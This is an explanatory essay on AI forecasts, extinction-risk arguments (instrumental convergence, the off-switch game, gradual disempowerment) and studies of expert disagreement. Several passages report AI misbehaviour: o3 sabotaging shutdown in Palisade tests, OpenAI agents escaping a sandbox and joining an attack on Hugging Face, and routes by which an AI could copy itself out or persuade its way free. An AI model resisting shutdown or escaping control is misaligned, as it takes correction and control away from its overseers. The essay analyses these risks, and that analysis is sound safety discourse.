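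The foundation also published a score of 99.9 per cent for Astra on the same day. It had run the model with different software, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps track of during a long game. The foundation treats 62.7 as the fair figure for comparing models, and comparing 99.9 with the 0.5 from March gives the model credit for the software. But customers use a model and its software together, so the higher figure may be a better guide to what a finished product could do. A person who tries a good model with poor software can also underrate the model.

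These games are easy for a computer to score, so Karpathy would expect fast progress on them. In paid work, by contrast, AI was still failing at more than 95 per cent of remote freelance projects in April 2026, according to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026).

### Experts have been wrong in both directions

Professional forecasters have underestimated AI too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists put the chance at 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters at 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent test results that the median expert on its newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

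But the experts who made forecasts for METR's 2025 trial expected AI to speed up the programmers, and it slowed them down. Experts seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would pass tests and overestimated how quickly that would help people at work.

Karpathy had made the opposite complaint only six months before his April post. *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025) describes an interview in which he said that the industry was overselling its agents ("It's slop") and that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, was about ten years away. The two statements can be reconciled. Much better coding agents came out over the following winter, and in April he was praising them for technical work without claiming that general intelligence had arrived. Still, anyone relying on his October verdict would have been out of date by spring.

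Kokotajlo has changed his dates twice. His scenario of April 2025 had AI transforming itself in 2027. By that November he was saying "around 2030", which sceptics reasonably took as a sign that the warners had been too hasty. A year later he moved back, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as saying that the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, would happen "in 2027 after all". The blogger Zvi is very worried himself, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he thinks some forecasters overreacted and puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below half. Forecasts that move by three years and back again within 20 months are weak evidence for either side.

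### What the public cannot see

Kokotajlo's latest change followed a report on models that nobody outside Anthropic can buy. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding that scores on Anthropic's internal index of ability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI's help with the research accounted for most of the acceleration.

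This extends the argument that people judge AI by the wrong product. If companies keep their strongest models internal for months, even a programmer who pays for the best agent on sale will underrate them. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

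Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, however. METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Staff with access to the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but people's estimates of their own speed have often been wrong. The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't responsible, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that spending and other inputs explain much of it.

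*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, makes the most detailed case against the benchmark trends. OpenAI and Google have published how often their agents succeed at real tasks inside the companies. Naam calculates from these data that the agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts extended from benchmark scores give task lengths of roughly nine and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

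Some of that difference was predictable. An expert who knows the project might work up to ten times faster than the people METR tests, so a task METR rates at ten hours could take an employee one. That still leaves a three- to fourfold gap. Researchers may also give their agents harder work as they come to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement.

How much Naam's gap matters depends on how fast real-world performance is growing. The gap is a factor of 33, or about five doublings. If performance on real work doubled every four months, as it does on the benchmarks, agents would reach the level in the charts about 20 months later than the charts show. Naam argues that real work isn't keeping up, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. He may be right, but four months is a short time to judge a trend.

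### One engineer, two mistakes

Shumer told readers in February 2026 that if AI "even kind of works" at something, they could be almost certain it would do it nearly perfectly in six months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 provides a good test of that claim. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks (measured by how long they take a person) that OpenAI's agents completed rose from 23 to 46 per cent, which is remarkable progress but still far from nearly perfect.

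The average also combines very different success rates on tasks that one engineer might do in the same week. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

An engineer might give an agent equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, see it succeed at 52 per cent of them overall, and conclude that it works about half the time. Her estimate would be 27 percentage points too low for monitoring, so she would waste hours watching training runs herself. It would be 27 points too high for serving code, so she would hand over work that fails three times in four.

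Both complaints about the public can be true because AI's capabilities are jagged. Judging a model from a few answers, as people judge one another, makes some people too dismissive and others too trusting, and a better average opinion of AI wouldn't correct either mistake. Colleagues usually learn to work around a person whose abilities are this uneven, but people meet a new AI model every few months and have to start again.

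The people who most often see the agents fail don't dismiss them. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power. An agent that fails more than half the time at longer tasks can evidently still be very valuable to someone who knows which tasks to give it.

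## How do warners get from a misdirected machine to human extinction?

People can usually stop the AI agents of 2026 and repair the damage they do. Safety warners expect to lose that ability, and their argument for human extinction has five premises:

1. People will build AI that is much abler than they are.
2. Its goals will differ from theirs.
3. Almost any goal will give it reasons to gain resources and avoid being stopped.
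4. People won't be able to correct it.
5. They won't get a second attempt.

The argument doesn't depend on the machine being conscious or hating anyone. Stephen Hawking compared people to ants whose nest is on land that an engineer wants to flood for a reservoir.

### Machines much abler than people

Warners see no reason to think that human intelligence is close to the maximum. Unlike a data centre, a brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts. Many people who build AI agree. According to Amadori and colleagues, nearly all experts who expect superintelligence soon accept that nobody could control an unaligned one. The optimists among them believe someone will solve alignment in time.

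Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea. They argue that people's abilities come mainly from mastering tools, which now include AI, so the fair comparison is between an AI and a trained team with its own tools. They predict that AI won't meaningfully beat such teams at forecasting events like elections. Much of what happens in an election is unpredictable, and they think a good team can already predict nearly all of the rest. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

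Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, replied that evolution on the savannah never selected people for accurate forecasting, so people are unlikely to have reached the limit of how accurate forecasts can be. Narayanan and Kapoor think he missed their point about tools. Their predictions are at least checkable, though people could dispute the result of the one about persuasion. If a machine talks someone into giving money to charity, it isn't obvious whether the gift was against that person's interests.

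Both sides agree that machines are far better than people at chess, where enormous amounts of calculation help. They disagree about how many important tasks are like chess. The question matters most for AI research, because an AI that excelled at it could improve itself at everything else.

### Goals that differ from ours

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers reward the right behaviour. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares build on this to argue that a superintelligence trained by anything like current methods would almost certainly cause human extinction. They describe modern AI as grown rather than crafted, since engineers don't choose, or understand, the billions of numbers that training produces. They compare training to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, but whose descendants invented sweeteners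 that contain no energy. That would have been hard to predict from the selection pressure alone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to want things just as strange, and they think very few of the things it might want would allow people to survive.

The weak point is the step from "the machine's goals could be wrong" to "its goals will almost certainly be lethal". Training doesn't pick goals at random. Dog breeders knew nothing about genetics and still produced reliably friendly animals. Warners can answer that a dog can't work out which traits the breeder wants and fake them. That is a good reason to distrust how a clever machine behaves during training, but it doesn't justify near-certainty that its goals will be lethal.

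Hinton and Bengio hold a weaker form of the argument. Hinton thinks that an AI with goals will soon work out that more control would help it achieve them, but he doesn't think the outcome is settled. In 2025 he suggested building in something like a mother's instincts, because a mother and baby are the best example he knows of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. Bengio thinks the danger comes from combining great intelligence with the ability to pursue goals. In June 2025 he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Both men need to show only that the chance of extinction is too high to accept, even if extinction is unlikely. To refute this, an opponent would have to show that the risk is tiny, which is much harder than finding a gap in Yudkowsky and Soares's case for near-certainty.

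### Why a chess player might resist the off switch

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a robot built to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do so because it can't win games while switched off and could win more of them with more computing power. In 2012 Bostrom used the term "instrumental convergence" for this tendency of very different final goals to lead to the same intermediate ones, including staying in operation, keeping one's present goals and gaining resources.

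A machine can have reason to stay on even if it doesn't value its own survival, because staying on keeps more options open. Suppose it can bring about any of five outcomes if it stays on, but only one if someone switches it off. If its goal ranks the six outcomes in a random order, the chance that being off ranks first is one in six. If the machine could bring about 99 outcomes by staying on, the chance falls to one in 100. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in 2021. Turner has since cautioned against treating them as forecasts about real systems, whose goals are not random.

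LeCun thinks the idea confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate. He argues that people want power over one another because they evolved as a social species, whereas orangutans, which are nearly as clever but live mostly alone, show little interest in dominating others. In his view, engineers would have to build such a drive into a machine, and they have no reason to.

Russell answered LeCun in their 2019 exchange on Facebook with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that would disable the person, its best plan includes pressing the button. The robot needs no hatred or survival instinct to do this, which refutes LeCun's claim that resistance requires a special drive. But the robot is dangerous because fetching coffee is its only goal. If it also cared strongly about not hurting people, it would leave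 the button alone, even if that meant failing to fetch the coffee. Instrumental convergence therefore gives a machine a reason to resist, but its other values can outweigh that reason. The reason is also weak for small jobs, such as summarising a report, which a machine can do without seizing power.

Warners often cite experiments by Palisade Research, which gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. In 2025 Palisade reported that o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and still sabotaged it in seven when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then investigated the cause and found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems.

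The models seem to have resisted shutdown in order to complete a task, not to stay on for its own sake. Omohundro's chess robot resists for the same reason, so this is not very reassuring. A clearer instruction solved the problem, which is more reassuring, though a future model might have stronger incentives to ignore one.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explores how to give a machine an incentive to leave its off switch alone. It proposes a machine that pursues whatever a particular person values while remaining unsure what that is.

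The machine is considering an action worth *U* to the person, and it has three choices. It can act without asking, which yields *U*. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose it thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
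- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because a person who knows the true value allows the good action and stops the bad one.

The machine therefore gains 6 by keeping the switch. In general its gain from deferring is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where *π*(*U*) is the probability that the person lets an action of value *U* go ahead, and 𝔼 means the average over the machine's beliefs. If the person always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either way. The person's decision gives the machine free information about what it is trying to achieve, so it has no reason to prevent that decision.

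The result weakens when people make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with the same probability whether the action is good or bad:

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Human error rate above which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | −2 | 6 | 43 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 7 | 9 | 18 per cent |
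| 99 per cent | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 10 | 10 | 0 |

At 60 per cent confidence, a machine that stops deferring switches itself off, which is harmless. In the other rows it goes ahead without permission. Sometimes it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, for example, that a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't give the child an off switch. But a machine that is confident and wrong will also deny adults an off switch. Yudkowsky has long made a related objection, that a machine that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to defer to them.

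The game also leaves out other ways for the machine to learn what the person wants. If it has them, it may do better to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. In the game, the person is also the only judge of *U*, sees an honest description of the plan and understands its consequences. A superintelligence's plans might be far too complicated for a person to understand.

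Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that a machine less certain than the evidence warrants becomes less useful, and that the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. A company under commercial pressure would be tempted to make its machine more confident. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of machine beliefs and human errors, on the grounds that the original's mathematical assumptions about both are typically unrealistic.

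The off-switch game's largest assumption is that the machine already cares about what the person values and treats the person's choice as evidence about those values. Without that assumption, asking the person is never better for the machine than the best of its other options. The game shows that a powerful machine could rationally accept correction, which some warners' stories seem to rule out, but it doesn't show how to train such a machine.

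### Only one attempt

Amadori and colleagues list several ways people might lose the ability to correct a superintelligence. It could copy itself to computers outside its makers' control. It could persuade its makers or the public to give it more freedom. It could also become so embedded in power grids and businesses that nobody dares to turn it off, which would require no deception.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers would have only one chance to get a superintelligence right. Engineers normally learn from failures, but if a superintelligence failed, nobody would be left to learn from it. Everything engineers learned earlier would come from systems too weak to take over, and a method that works on those may fail on the first system strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't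 bring back for repairs.

LeCun compares AI to the turbojet. Engineers made jet engines extraordinarily reliable through decades of testing and improvement, though nobody had proved in advance that they would be safe. He expects AI to develop in the same way, starting with systems about as clever as a rat or a cat and designed with guardrails that they can't ignore. He also expects better AIs to stop any dangerous one that someone builds.

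Warners reply that an AI, unlike a failed engine, might hide its faults from inspectors, and that nobody yet knows how to build the better AI. AI systems also might not police one another. At Hugging Face, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the same attack. But that incident also supports LeCun, because it was a serious failure that people survived and studied. How well such lessons apply to later systems depends on the size of the jump from the last system that people can stop to the first that they can't. Engineers will get many useful chances to learn if progress is steady, but they may get hardly any if AI research becomes automated in a few months.

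A machine that escaped control might still leave people alive, but warners usually argue that it would take the resources people depend on, for instance by covering the land with data centres and power stations. In the bad ending of *AI 2027*, the AI releases a biological weapon and armed drones kill the survivors, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025).

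Some critics think a superintelligence would give up almost nothing by sparing humanity, since the Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that the same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune was about $77, and that Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. But some people do pay to protect gorillas, because they care a little about them. Extinction therefore requires a machine that hardly cares about people at all, and the case for expecting one is only as strong as the case about what goals the machine would have.

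### Losing control without a rebellion

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower route in which no machine rebels. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well mainly because they need people to function. In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of economic output, and workers receive about 60 per cent of that output. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave many of them a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Voting and boycotts help too, but people underestimate how much this dependence protects them because it has always existed.

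AI could remove people's influence over society through decisions that each make sense at the time. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to a faster rival. Young people stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which gives employers another reason to use AI. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less need to please its citizens. People could try to protect their incomes through politics, but the companies that profit from AI would have the money to sway politicians and public opinion. Brynjolfsson argues that workers lose bargaining power when employers can replace them, and Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to citizens and audiences.

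In the milder version of this future, people stay rich but control less and less of what happens. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures remain marginal to the states around them even though some of their artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. People may get little warning, since in one simplified model wages rise for years before they collapse.

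The cultural argument is the least familiar. A belief that destroys the people who hold it has usually died out with them, which limits how destructive beliefs can become. If AI systems produce and spread most ideas, an ideology could keep spreading even if it killed its human followers.

Some evidence already supports the early steps. At the software company that doubled its output with AI, people came to review a smaller share of the code changes, and this required no deception. The later steps are much more speculative. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and gas, and it has remained one while getting much of its public money from them rather than from its citizens' work. Many states may have become responsive because they depended on their citizens, but they may not need that dependence to stay responsive. People would also have capable AI advisers, some of which might warn them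 about what was happening. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people could see the problem and still fail to get rival companies and countries to act on it together.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume technology keeps advancing without interruption as humans lose power. If AI stopped at 90 per cent of the work, the people doing the rest could still go on strike.

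### What slow diffusion can and can't prevent

The normal-technology view offers the most developed alternative to both routes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Moving from development to deployment requires product design, training, reorganisation and often changes in the law, and they expect this to take decades. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. On this view, slow deployment gives people time to notice problems and respond to them.

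Their original essay also distinguishes intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. A brilliant system with no access to money, networks or machinery can't do much, and people decide what access it gets. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to demand reliable work on minor jobs before trusting AI with major ones. Companies can also limit each system's permissions, monitor it and install automatic cut-outs, as engineers do with other dangerous equipment. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without aligning it didn't seem particularly hard. Because some controls will fail, their top priority is resilience, making society better at absorbing damage whatever its source.

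Warners answer that slow diffusion holds back useful work more than harm. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told the political scientist Mounk that AI faces many bottlenecks before it can have good or bad effects, especially for anyone who wants to integrate it into the economy and get something useful from it. A hospital needs approvals, training and insurance before it can use AI, but an agent breaking into a computer needs none of them. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, so a dangerous system could do harm before it had any customers. Finally, Kulveit and colleagues' scenario depends on gradual adoption by ordinary institutions, so it could unfold even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly.

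Control also requires people to understand what they are controlling. The column in Prospect is sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor but objects to calling AI a "normal" technology because, unlike an electric motor, it can leave people unsure why it did something. For about a day in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok answered questions on all sorts of subjects with debunked claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. When the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked why, Grok quoted an instruction to accept the story as real. She suspected that an engineer had made an error, but Grok could also have invented the explanation.

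None of these replies refutes the case for limiting what AI systems can reach, but they make "not particularly hard" look too confident, especially after OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox the company had tested.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position has moved since 2025. They used to say little about AI that improves itself, because they thought researchers were nowhere near it and that obstacles in the outside world would remain even if it arrived. But they admitted in a footnote that self-improvement would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improving AI. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly, and they want "dramatic institutional change". They count alignment as one defence among several and still want resilience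 to be the central one.

They haven't accepted the warners' picture, though. They see a widening gap between tasks a computer can score and open-ended ones, and expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced in their first tests. They also say that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics wrongly assume superintelligence would overcome every practical obstacle. That criticism applies well to predictions of sudden economic transformation, but less well to a machine that is trying to get around the obstacles, because such a machine only has to find one it can overcome.

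### Can anything count against the argument?

Andreessen complained in 2023 that the warners had no testable hypothesis. Barnett and two colleagues at Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, made a similar criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025. They said warners count an AI's misbehavior as evidence for their theory, while some explain good behavior by saying the AI is too weak to rebel or is hiding its intentions.

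Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an ending can be easier to predict than the path to it. Anyone can predict that a chess program will beat an amateur, even without knowing which moves it will play. That prediction is reliable because people have watched millions of chess games, but nobody has watched a superintelligence take on humanity. The critics are right that no safe experiment could test the whole argument, but experiments can test parts of it, such as whether models resist shutdown and whether clear instructions stop them from resisting. If warners count bad results from these tests as evidence for their argument, good results should make them at least a little less confident.

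The probabilities people attach to catastrophe don't get around this difficulty:

| Who | When | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks, AI safety researcher | 2023 | 80 per cent, up from 20 in 2021 | extinction after losing control of superintelligence |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | April 2023 | 46 per cent | an irreversibly ruined future within ten years of powerful AI |
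| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | 20 per cent | the death of most people within the same ten years |
| Bengio | 2023 | about 20 per cent | a catastrophic outcome |
| Hinton | December 2024 | 10 to 20 per cent | extinction within 30 years |
| Amodei | September 2025 | 25 per cent | things going "really, really badly" |

Hinton has also given a figure above 50 per cent as his own view, before allowing for colleagues who disagree with him. The list that Amadori and colleagues reproduce puts Christiano at 50 per cent under the heading of extinction, though he thought most people would probably survive.

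Estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction rest on personal judgement. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but there is no record of civilisations that built superintelligence and no accepted theory from which to calculate the risk. A good record of predicting elections or wars doesn't show that someone can judge an event that has never happened. In *At a glance*, an index of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a 2024 piece on these estimates as about "pseudo-quantification".

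A survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 shows how unreliable estimates of this risk are. When asked about the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median respondent said 5 per cent. Another group was asked only about cases where this happened because people couldn't control the AI. Their median answer was 10 per cent, even though this narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one.

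Small differences in confidence about the premises also produce large differences in the conclusion. Someone who gives each of the five premises a 95 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, ends up with 77 per cent for the conclusion. At 80 per cent each, the result is 33 per cent, and at 50 per cent each, it is 3 per cent. LeCun's estimate of practically zero is just as much a judgement, and to hold it he would need to be almost certain that at least one of the five premises is false.

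## Why do well-informed people still disagree?

Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton shared a Turing Award, but LeCun dismisses the risk of human extinction from AI, while Hinton takes it very seriously. Both know how AI works, so ignorance of the technology can't explain their disagreement. Researchers have looked for other explanations by analyzing interviews, surveying experts, and paying people on opposite sides to argue with one another for eight weeks.

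### Where the arguments part

In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong analysed nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American programme whose guests usually talk for two or three hours. Language models summarised what each guest said about AI's effects and extracted 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them. They sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. For example, "radiologists still have jobs" is a factual premise, and "cheaper scans create more work for radiologists" is a causal one.

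The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and looked for where each pair conflicted. Koçak and colleagues call a disagreement a root if it doesn't depend on any of the pair's other disagreements. If the two speakers settled a root, the disagreements that depend on it would disappear too.

One pair is LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Neither disputes that extinction would be terrible, but LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, while Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. In the models' analysis, that clash and three others stem from a disagreement over one forecast, whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. The two men also disagree about whether well-behaved AIs could contain a rogue one,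 and about whether people's past success at finding countermeasures is any guide to a disaster that allows no second chance.

Values matter more in the disagreement between Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but Altman isn't alarmed and Dalio wants governments to treat the losses as an emergency. Part of their disagreement is about cause and effect, and evidence could settle it. They differ on whether the gains will spread or stay with a few people, and on whether displaced workers will recover without government help. But they also disagree about whether the change is worth the damage to social stability, and whether something that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action on behalf of those it hurts. Those are questions of values that evidence can't settle. The comparison is a little unfair to Dalio, who gave his interview in 2019, three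 years before ChatGPT.

Across all the contradictory pairs, the shares in per cent were as follows, with definitions making up the small remainder:

| Type of claim | Extinction: root disagreements | Extinction: all premises | Jobs: root disagreements | Jobs: all premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| causes | 40.1 | 28.6 | 37.8 | 29.0 |
| forecasts | 25.7 | 10.7 | 47.8 | 18.9 |
| current or past facts | 19.0 | 38.6 | 7.5 | 33.8 |
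| values | 11.1 | 16.6 | 6.7 | 15.8 |

Guests talked a lot about facts but seldom disagreed about them, so the two columns for each topic differ. They would match if guests had disagreed equally often about every type of claim. On jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about what will happen.

Many apparent opponents didn't contradict each other. Pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions were incompatible 82 per cent of the time on extinction, but only 37 per cent of the time on jobs. For example, someone who expects AI to create new occupations and someone who expects it to hurt today's clerks can both be right.

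Koçak and colleagues summarise the extinction debate as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something its makers design, with only the drives they give it. Warners see its abilities and faults as emerging in ways its makers can't foresee. The researchers summarise the jobs debate as continuity versus rupture, meaning whether the history of earlier machines still applies once machines can do intellectual work. Both summaries are the researchers' own reading of long lists of arguments, and other readers might have chosen different ones.

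### How far to trust the count

All the material comes from one podcast, which favours scientific and technical arguments. A programme that interviewed more trade unionists or civil-rights lawyers might well have produced more disagreements about values. Even here, values accounted for about a third of the disagreements over AI companions, where guests argued about what counts as a real relationship. There were too few disagreements on that topic to show that values mattered more than their share of the premises would predict.

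Relying on language models as coders is another weakness. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared the arguments with summaries that models had written, not with the interviews. Their review also covered only the extraction, so it can't show whether the models identified the right roots.

The LeCun–Yampolskiy pair gives some reason for doubt. In two of its three roots, a claim by LeCun conflicts with the same Yampolskiy claim, that an existential disaster allows no second chance. If the two men agreed about that, both disagreements would probably disappear, so the models may have counted one root twice. The models also classed one of these two roots as a disagreement about facts, but it is about whether a past pattern will hold in a new situation, which is closer to a forecast.

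A count of disagreements also doesn't measure how much each one matters. Two people might disagree about five technical details and one question of value, such as how much risk to accept in order to cure diseases, and their whole dispute might depend on the question of value. Koçak and colleagues reply, correctly, that their models recovered values that speakers had left unstated, but recovering a value doesn't show how much weight the speaker gives it.

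Koçak and colleagues also have no separate category for disagreements about what counts as good evidence. They acknowledge this and put such disagreements under values. The omission could be serious, because a person who distrusts long theoretical arguments may reject the case for extinction risk without having a rival theory of how AI will develop.

### Is it a matter of what people have read?

Field (2025) surveyed experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied rated nine statements on a five-point scale.

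The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. This resembles the contrast between design and emergence, but the clusters overlap. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

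Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. Only 21 per cent knew instrumental convergence, the idea behind Omohundro's chess robot, well or fairly well. People who knew it less well were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The pattern was similar for scalable oversight, which means ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among those who knew this term, 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

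Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. But worry could equally lead people to read about safety, and people who find the basic idea silly are unlikely to study its vocabulary. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that risks are overstated was also weak, at 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other.

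The sample makes the link harder to interpret. About 10 per cent of the people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in safety were probably more likely to do so. Safety researchers made up only 9 per cent of respondents. Their nine average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were just seven of them. Most of them had taken part in a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety, which also supported the study.

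These few people could account for part of the pattern. Suppose 25 respondents knew about scalable oversight, and four of them thought people could always turn AI off. If the 25 included seven safety researchers who all disagreed, leaving those seven out would raise the share who agreed from 16 per cent to 22 per cent (four out of 18), still well below the other group's 41 per cent.

Field's survey included a small experiment on whether reading can change people's opinions. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short readings, including a piece by Stuart Russell on alignment and a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between readings weren't statistically significant. The test was weak, however, because the reading took only five minutes.

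### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a much stronger one. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The journal *Risk Analysis* published an account of it in 2025.

The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent. It also recruited 11 people, including safety researchers, who were concerned about AI and who it expected would put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent. "Catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

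The sceptics read the main arguments for AI risk and questioned experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Participants debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with an opponent, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
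|---|---|---|
| catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10 per cent | 25 per cent |
| catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12 per cent | 20 per cent |
| AI kills more than 60 per cent of people before 2100 | 1 per cent | 32 per cent |
| AI outdoes people in over 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90 per cent | 88 per cent |
| AI causes extinction or other severe harm within 1,000 years | 30 per cent | 40 per cent |
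| year when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small changes in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because politicians and the public had started taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. This is better evidence than Field's against the idea that sceptics haven't heard the arguments.

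This stubbornness also appears outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed 29 scholars who had completed adversarial collaborations. About 34 per cent reported a change of belief, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

The two groups agreed far more about the next thousand years than about this century. Both expected AI to become very capable by 2100, but the sceptics thought it would take centuries longer to displace people as the main force in the world. They also thought that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that society would respond to warning signs, and that AI systems were less likely to develop goals that lead to extinction.

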